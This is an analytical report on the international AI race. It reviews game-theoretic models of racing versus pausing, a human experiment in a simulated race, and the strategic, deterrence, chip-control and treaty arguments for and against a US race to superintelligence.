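If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers become careful without a rule. Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful but tend to become reckless, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. Below 33%, the same rule leaves them worse off, because the gain from speed outweighs the setbacks. The middle range grows with more than two developers, since a single reckless competitor is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

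In a long race, income along the way and the cost of safety matter most. In Han and colleagues' example, two developers share an income (b) of 4 per round, and working safely costs each of them 1 (c). If both work safely, each earns 1 per round. If both work unsafely, each earns 2 but keeps it only with probability 1 − p. Without monitoring, universal caution is better only if p is above 50%, but developers who copy their rivals can keep one another cautious at lower risks. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

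That conclusion depends on measuring welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public, who would gain from faster products and suffer in a disaster. The omission is minor for a faulty photo filter, but with a system that could damage hospitals or power grids, developers could be right that speed benefits them and still leave everyone else worse off.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

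In both of these models, the worst outcome for a player is to end up with nothing. Someone who fears extinction would object that everyone dying is far worse than losing a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be worse than defeat. It uses four quantities to model two states that each decide once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause.

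The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. If the race ends safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. C is the harm that uncontrolled superintelligence does to both states, and C = 5 means a catastrophe five times as bad as a safe win is good. Technological uncertainty is σ.

A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, and one that races has a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. If s is a state's own safety and s′ its rival's, its expected payoff is

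P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [s′(1 − W) − (1 − s′)C]

If both states make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant. A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If the two are otherwise equal, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82% when σ = 0.1, but only to 68% when σ = 0.2.

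Four outcomes are possible:

- In safe harmony, both states pause because catastrophe is too costly to risk.
- In preemption, both race because each fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe. A prisoner's dilemma is one form of this.
- In the trust outcome, both prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- In subversion, the leader pauses, because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races to catch up.

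Roussel and colleagues give formulas for the values of C at which each state changes its decision. For two equal rivals, the values are as follows.

| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Preemption | Trust | Safe harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

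Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, requires a gap between the two. Suppose W = 1, σ = 0.1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. The leader then has a 95% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and it pauses whatever the laggard does. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to 18%, which makes it worth the risk for the laggard unless C exceeds about 3.9. A careful leader can therefore face a reckless laggard even though both agree about how bad a catastrophe would be.

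A smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. A larger role for luck in deciding the winner does too, because a state then gains less by cutting corners. Roussel and colleagues represent luck with σ, which they describe as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. That description is slightly misleading, since one side always wins in their equations.

The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues cite data from more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes, and an earlier survey in which the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. Median estimates for human extinction are often around 5%. These figures are estimates of the danger of advanced AI as a whole, but the model's input is how much more dangerous it is to race than to pause, with the danger of pausing set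 at zero.

Anyone who thinks that loss of control could kill everyone would put C far above 9. If governments agreed and accepted the 15%, equal rivals in this model would stop racing without a treaty. Governments have not stopped racing, so either they think the risk or the harm is much lower, or the model leaves out something important. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of the harm is rising, and cite public letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration signed by 28 countries, and the founding of state AI safety institutes. These are signs of growing concern, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against a rival's victory, and the perceived value of winning may also have risen.

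### Prisoner's dilemma or problem of trust

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) used a simpler model and reached a less hopeful result. Two identical countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either accelerates, each country loses c because of the added danger.

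A country that accelerates against a slower rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) and pays c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With invented values of 10 for coming first, 2 for coming second and x = 0.25, the gain from accelerating is 2, so both countries accelerate if the danger lowers each country's payoff by less than 2. If it lowers payoffs by more, neither country wants to be the only one to accelerate, and mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium in what game theorists call a coordination game.

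Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, however large c becomes. Once a rival has accelerated, a country suffers c whatever it does, so it does better to accelerate too and improve its chance of coming first. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe that hits everyone likewise cancels out when each player compares its options, so players race as if the catastrophe did not exist.

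In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses alone still reduces the risk slightly, because it has some chance of winning, and if it wins, there is no catastrophe. For equal rivals with σ = 0.1, pausing alone cuts the total risk from 15% to about 12%. Because this reduction is small, C has to be almost 9 before a state will pause while its rival races. The two models therefore disagree largely about how much one side's restraint reduces the danger when the other side keeps racing.

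A simple game, with payoffs invented for this report, illustrates this point. Two equally matched countries each choose to race or pause. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If only one races, it is certain to win but creates a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the total risk either stays at 15% or doubles to 30%.

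| Choices | A country's expected payoff | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| It pauses, rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.6 |
| Both race, total risk 15% | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| Both race, total risk 30% | 0.35 − 0.3C | 0.05 | −0.85 |

When the rival pauses, pausing is better than racing if 0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C, which means C must be above about 2.33. Below that value, each country does better by racing whether its rival races or pauses, yet both would prefer a mutual pause to a race. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, whether or not a second racer adds risk.

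When C is above 2.33, the result depends heavily on whether the second racer adds risk. If total risk stays at 15%, the term −0.15C cancels out and racing is always the better reply to racing. Each country's choice then depends on how far it trusts the other. At C = 4, a country should pause if it thinks its rival is more than 63% likely to pause. At C = 10, the threshold falls to 27%, because countries need less trust to cooperate when the catastrophe would be worse.

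If a second racer doubles the risk, a country that pauses while its rival races gives up 0.35 but avoids an extra 15% chance of catastrophe. Pausing is worth it once C exceeds the same 2.33. Above that value, pausing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the country doesn't need to trust its rival.

Which version is closer to reality depends on what happens to the loser's AI. If the first superintelligence prevents any other from being built or escaping control, only the winner's mistakes matter, and a second racer need not add risk. If both countries end up with powerful systems, either could lose control of its own, and two independent 15% risks give about a 28% chance that at least one does. The small gaps between today's companies make it more likely that several dangerous systems would exist at about the same time, which favours the version with more risk. This game assumes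 that the rivals are equally careful, so it excludes the possibility that a more careful country could lower its rival's risk by racing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) also call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which countries would cooperate if they could rely on each other. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for this view using a threshold for the probability of doom. It assumes that nobody gains or loses anything if nobody builds superintelligence. Building it alone is a bad bet once the probability of doom exceeds 1/(1 + k), where doom is k times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99.

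The forum post assumes that a mutual pause is worth nothing. But in Roussel and colleagues' model, a mutual pause still ends with one state building a safe superintelligence, so a state that pauses can still be the one to build it, only later. If the mutual pause in the small game were worth 0, as in the post, instead of 0.5, pausing would become the better reply to a pause only above C = 5.67. People who expect a pause to lead to safe AI later should find it easier to support than people who expect it to become permanent.

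### More players, more time and more choices

A model with two players and one decision doesn't capture the AI race well, because several companies compete and each can adjust its speed every month.

Repeated decisions may make restraint easier, since players in ordinary repeated games can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate later. But Abraham and colleagues note that AGI would arrive only once and end the game. Their model therefore includes a chance that AGI arrives in each round, and an income from ordinary AI until it does. Suppose that accelerating alone would gain a country 1 unit at the finish, after subtracting the expected harm. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, a country that will stick to one pace holds back if the normal pace earns it at least 0.11 units more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 1 unit. Restraint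 therefore gets harder to sustain as the finish seems closer. A threat to retaliate also works only if countries can detect acceleration.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a response to Amodei's call for pacing, models two firms that can choose any speed from zero to full at every moment, rather than only racing or pausing, while safety research advances at its own pace. Racing at full speed is still an equilibrium for both firms. In another equilibrium, firms with equal capability pause when that capability is somewhat above what safety research can handle, but race if it is too far above. The racing equilibrium remains even if safety research moves almost as fast as capability can. Allowing intermediate speeds therefore does not solve the problem of trust between the firms, and if they wait too long, they may lose the chance to solve it.

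*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the path to AGI as a series of games and includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment. These risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

More players usually make restraint harder. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is spread over more firms, they shift resources towards speed, and both the pace of development and the risk of existential catastrophe rise. Beyond a certain number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for each of them, but they still race. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three researchers work, that a firm that stays out suffers the catastrophe too, so it may as well take part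 and hope to win.

In the model, the effect of limiting computing power, a popular remedy, depends on how many firms compete. When many do, giving each firm more resources raises the risk of doom, so limits can help. Limits can backfire when there are only a few firms, because each would spend enough of any extra resources on safety to lower the risk. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals have less reason to hurry and may slow down as well.

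The amount of danger in these models is usually an assumption. Roussel and colleagues set the danger from racing at 15%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies and starts from a scenario in which full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, outside risk assessments with a government limit cut the chance to about 40%. Nobody has measured either number. The models can show how a given risk changes behaviour, but they provide no evidence of how large the risk is.

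They also treat each country or company as a single rational actor. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments consist of many people with their own interests, and that a president facing an election may choose what helps this year over what helps the country in twenty years. Companies have the same problem with investors and staff. The people who would have to adopt a policy of restraint could therefore reject it because it conflicts with their own interests, even if it would benefit the country.

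### How people behave in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported how real people play such a game. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each per round and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

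A winning or tied player, but not a losing one, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected more caution with a 90% maximum than with 60%, but people in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, with a negligible standardised difference of 0.03. They also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their choices, but it did not. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a small to moderate difference of 0.34 and 0.32 standard deviations from the other two groups.

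The prize may explain why a maximum setback risk of 90% did not deter people more. If two players choose Safe in all nine rounds, they tie and get 50 each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would take the lead and win all 100, with only a 10% risk of a setback. The rules reward a tiny lead almost as strongly as Armstrong and colleagues' model does.

The findings about competition come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that players tended to follow their rivals. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. In a more detailed regression, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high for a player whose own last choice had been Safe. But they were only about 1.3 times as high in an analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless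 than others throughout, and chance could plausibly explain that difference (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs in which both players liked to play Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind drives people to take risks is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was barely significant (p = 0.048), and only when the analysis included players' first-round choices. But for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further ahead went with slightly more risk-taking. The rules also gave players who were behind a special reason to gamble, since they faced no setback unless they caught up, whereas a country that lost a real race would still be exposed to a shared catastrophe.

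The players were members of the public with a few pounds at stake, and they had no boards, regulators or reputations to consider. More importantly, every player had a rival and only the size of the risk varied between groups, so the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without competition.

A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), gave the same game to frontier language models and extended it to more than two companies. The models followed more extreme strategies than the people had, so researchers studying larger races cannot safely substitute them for human players.

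## The argument that a rival must not get there first

In the models of the last section, a state's decision to race depends heavily on how much it fears a rival's victory. The strategic case for racing gives reasons why it should fear that victory a great deal. It has five premises:

1. A rival will build advanced AI whatever the leading country does.
2. The first to have it will gain a decisive advantage.
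3. The leader can keep its lead for long enough to use it.
4. The leader can control what it builds.
5. No agreement to hold back would last.

If all five are true, the leading country should go as fast as it can. If any is false, the argument weakens. For example, if coming first gives no decisive advantage, a country could accept coming second, and a country that cannot control its system does not win by building it first. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes that the argument looks straightforward but rests on several hidden premises that need separate examination. One premise that proponents seldom list is that the leader would use its power better than the rival would.

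### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years defeated the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he thinks a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's.

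He also thought China could compete by building power stations and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American methods. He therefore thought safety depended on a large American lead. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months to make its systems safer, but with a two-month lead it would have no margin.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved. The commissioners wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the AI industry's orders the highest defence priority. They defined AGI as something that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every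 task, which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of the term. A year later, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the USCC argued that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI "will control the encryption of the digital economy".

The Trump administration has used similar language. It titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and promised in it to remove regulations it considered unnecessary. After Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, President Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. Leavy (2026) sided with the president in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

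AI companies make their own version of this argument, which is that a careful developer should lead so that careless ones do not. Amodei argues that if careful developers refused to build AI, either people would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would end up with it. He also thinks going too fast is reckless. Anthropic's answer was to stay at the front and make safety something companies compete on, which he calls a race to the top.

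Amodei asks for less than Aschenbrenner does. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026, Patel asked him why China and the United States should not both have very powerful AI. Amodei replied that there would probably be one or a few critical moments when AI gives whoever is ahead a large advantage in national security. He did not want the leader to take control of the world, and he observed that "the other side is always catching up". He wanted democracies to have "the stronger hand" when countries negotiate the rules, and a temporary lead could be enough to give them that.

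In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. Amodei may well be sincere, but any company can call itself the careful one, and the argument gives each of them the same reason to stay ahead.

### China's intentions

At least one large Chinese company has said publicly that it wants to build superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. He described three stages, in which AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, to AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would spend more.

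The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI widely. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, the State Council set a target of over 70% adoption for AI agents and new smart devices by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a strategy in which Chinese developers release open models, and factories and logistics firms adopt them cheaply and generate real-world data by using them. USCC regards this as an advantage that may outlast America's lead on benchmarks. A country following this strategy is competing hard to spread AI through its economy rather than to build the first superintelligence.

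Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or actions to suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry.

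Chinese companies often publish their models, which supports this conclusion because a country that expected AI to give it a decisive advantage would be unlikely to let its rivals download it. But outsiders can see only limited evidence, and a secret programme would leave few public traces. A government that is content with adoption today could also change its mind after a breakthrough. Aschenbrenner's argument was partly a forecast of such a change. He admitted that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but expected it to mobilise once it understood what AGI would mean for national power.

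China's official hostility to American proposals is weak evidence of whether it wants superintelligence. Its commerce ministry rejected Amodei's essay within days, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. But the essay also asked Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. A government with no interest in superintelligence would also object to those measures.

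The first premise requires only that a rival will build advanced AI, whether or not it is trying to win. With Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the frontier, there is little doubt that Chinese companies will continue. Their motives would matter more if the United States slowed down. A rival determined to win would overtake it, but one that learns from American models, partly by training on their outputs, would have less to learn from and might slow down as well. Nobody knows how much of China's recent progress depends on American models in this way, but that dependence affects how much the United States would lose by being cautious more than any statement from Beijing does.

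### What the winner would gain

The argument for a decisive advantage usually starts with recursive self-improvement, which is supposed to turn a small lead into a large one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects while building an economic, industrial and finally military advantage. At that point, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the leader might be able to hold its position indefinitely.

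On Aschenbrenner's figures, the military advantage depends heavily on the size of the lead. If a century of military progress takes ten years, each year of lead equals ten years of ordinary progress, and a lead of two or three years matches the coalition's advantage over Iraq. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days would equal about two and a half years of ordinary progress. But Aschenbrenner thinks that in a very rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate systems at roughly human level from far superior ones, which could shut down an opponent's forces by hacking alone. That claim depends on how sudden the explosion is, and the Gulf War provides no evidence about that.

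*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes a related objection. Proponents of racing seem to imagine a level of capability that gives whoever reaches it a decisive advantage over anyone one level below. But a decisive advantage could require a lead of several levels, because each new level might bring only a moderate improvement in weapons or planning. A country could then be first to superintelligence and still be too close to its rival to dominate it.

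James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that even a large lead would be enough. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025) points out that nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than a tenth of the American population, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk of nuclear war. If AI made a country vastly richer, it would be stronger, but its conflicts with other nuclear powers would still depend on how much risk each side would accept.

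To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them. A first strike would require finding and destroying submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that the leader could never rehearse. If a country had 200 hidden warheads and an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.97% chance of destroying each one.

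The warheads would not be independent if an attacker could disable the command system that launches them. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems more thoroughly from outside networks, and that most such damage would be temporary. He wrote that in 2025, and AI has since become much better at breaking into networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's hardened company network makes it riskier to assume that existing defences are good enough, though it does not show that the model could reach an isolated nuclear command system.

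Defence has similar problems. An opponent could respond to better missile defences with decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, or weapons that don't travel by missile. Russia's development of a long-range nuclear torpedo appears to be partly a response to American missile defence. The country with better AI would also need time to build factories, train crews and turn its designs into working equipment, and its rival could use that time to prepare.

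Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a former White House official, both interviewed by Rodriguez, similarly argue that AI cannot bring total dominance as long as a rival can still answer an attack with a devastating nuclear strike. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues more broadly that even with AI-designed "wonder weapons", powerful states would still face several old difficulties in turning military strength into the political results they want.

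Fearon adds an argument against racing that works even if he is wrong about nuclear deterrence. Even if someone can imagine an AI that gets past every countermeasure, for instance by controlling the minds of a country's leaders, nobody could safely trust any government with such power, including their own, so racing for it would make little sense. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) similarly asks Amodei why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that is powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

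Fearon's case has two gaps. Rendall and colleagues object that he sets superintelligence aside partly because nobody can define what it would do, although a threat can be likely even if it is hard to imagine, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's argument also applies only to nuclear powers, and only where their vital interests are at stake. He accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the region at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Coming second could therefore harm a country without leading to its conquest. This gives a country reason to stay close to the front, but it doesn't justify accepting a high risk of catastrophe to be first.

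### Speed as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, defends speed on grounds that don't depend on winning the race. In her chapter of the RAND collection, she argues that the long period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. States that cannot judge each other's intentions tend to assume the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through the uncertain period faster would leave less time for such mistakes.

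Kreps also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding once it exists. It could simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or how sanctions would affect an economy, and show leaders consequences they had missed. If both sides used systems with shared methods, their forecasts might partly agree even if their aims differed.

Her conclusion assumes that governments are open enough to follow one another's progress through published evaluations, the scale of training and similar signs. That openness is hard to combine with racing. She recognises that a state could lose out if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Competition is already working against openness. Anthropic, for example, withheld key evidence from METR's published estimate of its progress because the evidence could help other developers speed up. A faster race with less disclosure would bring more powerful systems sooner and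 leave each side as uncertain as before.

Fearon also gives a reason to doubt the forecasts. Nobody has test data for a war between the United States and China, so it would be very difficult to tell whether an AI's prediction was better than a general's or just more persuasive. Shared forecasts could still give diplomats something to discuss, but they would be dangerous if leaders took agreement between two systems as proof that both were right.

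Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter, thinks speed itself is destabilising because it encourages developers to cut corners. He and Kreps disagree about whether ignorance of a rival's progress is more dangerous than haste, but both want standards that outsiders can check. Kreps wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first", so her argument does not support a Manhattan Project.

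### Holding a lead by slowing the rival

Even a potentially decisive advantage is worth little if a rival can steal it. A spy who copies a model's weights gets the result of years of work. Aschenbrenner regarded this as the main weakness in the American position, because he thought China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and steal an automated AI researcher. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the same risk as a reason not to race. If companies cannot stop well-resourced thieves, a country that races also speeds up its rival's progress and is unlikely to gain a huge lead.

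Anyone who steals a model still needs the skill to use and improve it, and enough chips to run it on a large scale. Brundage expects computing power to be the main limit on states that steal or copy leading models. This is the best argument for export controls, because a government can stop a shipment of chips more easily than it can stop someone from copying a file.

Chinese companies had been using Nvidia's advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The US tightened its controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times reported that month that Moonshot, the company behind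 Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to rented computing power abroad entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

The report suggests that foreign chips matter a great deal to one of China's best developers. Its implications for the American lead are less clear, because the time between a company's releases is different from its distance behind the leader. Suppose Moonshot trails by 64 days whenever it releases a model, as it did in November, and falls a day further behind every day until the next release. With six months between releases, it would be about 155 days behind on average. If the interval doubled but each new model still arrived 64 days behind, the average would rise to about 246 days, making the American lead three months longer.

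The effect would be much larger if Moonshot needed twice as long to make the same progress. If the American companies kept their pace, their lead would then grow by six months every year. The reported estimate fits either case, and minor releases in between could make the gap smaller.

The estimate itself also warrants caution because it comes from unnamed sources, concerns one company and assumes a total loss of access, whereas the rule requires licences that the government can grant. Moonshot could find other suppliers, smugglers could bring in chips, and Chinese manufacturers could produce more. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought China's older manufacturing process would be good enough to build very large clusters within a few years. But USCC members Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller say Chinese production still falls short of demand, and they call for stricter enforcement.

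American policy has not been consistent either. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. In his interview with Patel, Amodei blamed the money that depends on such sales. Whatever the motive, a government that believed a few months' lead would decide the world's future would be unlikely to allow these sales.

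A longer national lead also doesn't automatically give any company time to be careful. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to "cash in" part of its lead by pausing for safety work. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to one another than to the best Chinese developers. If Anthropic paused for three months, OpenAI or Google would overtake it well before Moonshot caught up. The United States can use its lead for safety only if its companies slow down together, by agreement or because the law requires it.

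### Control of the winning system

Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously, and expected that developers might have to slow down at critical moments or move much of their computing power to alignment research. His case therefore assumes that time and computing power would be enough to solve the problem. METR's finding that current models are safe mainly because of their limited capabilities does not show that systems powerful enough to give a decisive advantage would be safe. If AI is as powerful as the racing argument assumes, its developers need much better evidence that they can control it than any developer has today.

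Somebody would also have to control the people in charge of superintelligence. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with superintelligence could never be overthrown, because robotic soldiers and police would obey every order. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home in the same way. They add that his plan relies on the government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned. A supporter of racing could answer that American courts and elections make such abuse less likely than in China. That is probably true today, but the same supporter expects superintelligence to end the balance of power between countries, and would have to explain why the balance within one country would survive.

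### Whether rivals could agree

Aschenbrenner called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand what it could gain by breaking the treaty, and would expect its rival to think the same. A country could quickly break out of the treaty's limits, and one that fell a few months behind might never catch up.

Salib (2026) is less pessimistic in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. He thinks China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. If he is right, the terms on offer are a large part of the problem. In his essay, Amodei asked for restraint at the frontier and continued denial of chips to China, which Beijing could easily read as a request to stay behind.

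Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting treaties to fail also depends on his belief in a decisive advantage. If a country that cheats can gain permanent dominance in a few months, hardly any agreement is safe. If it would gain only a temporary lead over a rival with nuclear weapons, cheating is worth less, and the other side has time to notice and respond. Verification would still be difficult, and the two governments would still have little trust in each other.

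### Which premises carry the argument

A short calculation helps to show which premises matter most. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of finishing first by p and its chance of losing control by r. Let V be how much worse a rival's victory would be than its own, and C the harm from losing control. Racing is worthwhile only if

p × V > r × C

Suppose that racing makes victory 20 percentage points more likely. If it also adds 2 points to the risk of losing control, racing is justified only if a rival's victory would be at least a tenth as bad as losing control. If it adds 10 points, the rival's victory would have to be at least half as bad.

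The claim of a decisive advantage matters most to the left-hand side, because such an advantage would make V large. The claim also supports the premise that no agreement would last, so if it is wrong, the racing case loses two premises. Fearon's argument implies that V is considerably smaller for a country with secure nuclear weapons, though not zero. Theft reduces V further, since a winner whose work is stolen does not stay ahead for long. The right-hand side depends entirely on whether developers can control much more capable systems, and do so under time pressure.

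China's intentions matter less than public debate suggests. Chinese companies will probably keep building advanced AI even if their government is not racing, and policymakers who accept this can still doubt that the first country to finish will dominate the others. Chip controls matter, but they do little to support the case for acceleration. If they work, they slow China, so the United States can widen its lead without its own developers speeding up, and even if they slow down somewhat. Speeding up is justified only if the benefit of finishing first is large enough, and the system controllable enough, to make the extra risk worth taking.

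## How racing can defeat its own purpose

Some critics of racing accept that superintelligence could let one country overpower all the others. They argue that this is why even a government that cares only about its own country should not race to build it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants supporters of racing two assumptions: that the first superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. It then works out what such governments would do. A country that races has to avoid or survive a war, keep control of the system it builds, and still be a democracy afterwards. Its overall chance of success can be poor even if its chance at each stage is good. For example, a hypothetical 80% chance at each stage gives only a 51% chance of getting through all three.

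### Attack before the finish

A superintelligence that could disable a country's nuclear weapons would take away that country's main protection against invasion. A government that saw a rival close to building one would therefore have a reason to strike, and it would have to do so before the system was finished, because afterwards it would be helpless.

Katzke and Futerman think a government might gamble that a non-nuclear strike, such as a cyberattack or a conventional attack on data centres and chip factories, would lead only to a limited war. These milder options could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would see less risk of full-scale retaliation.

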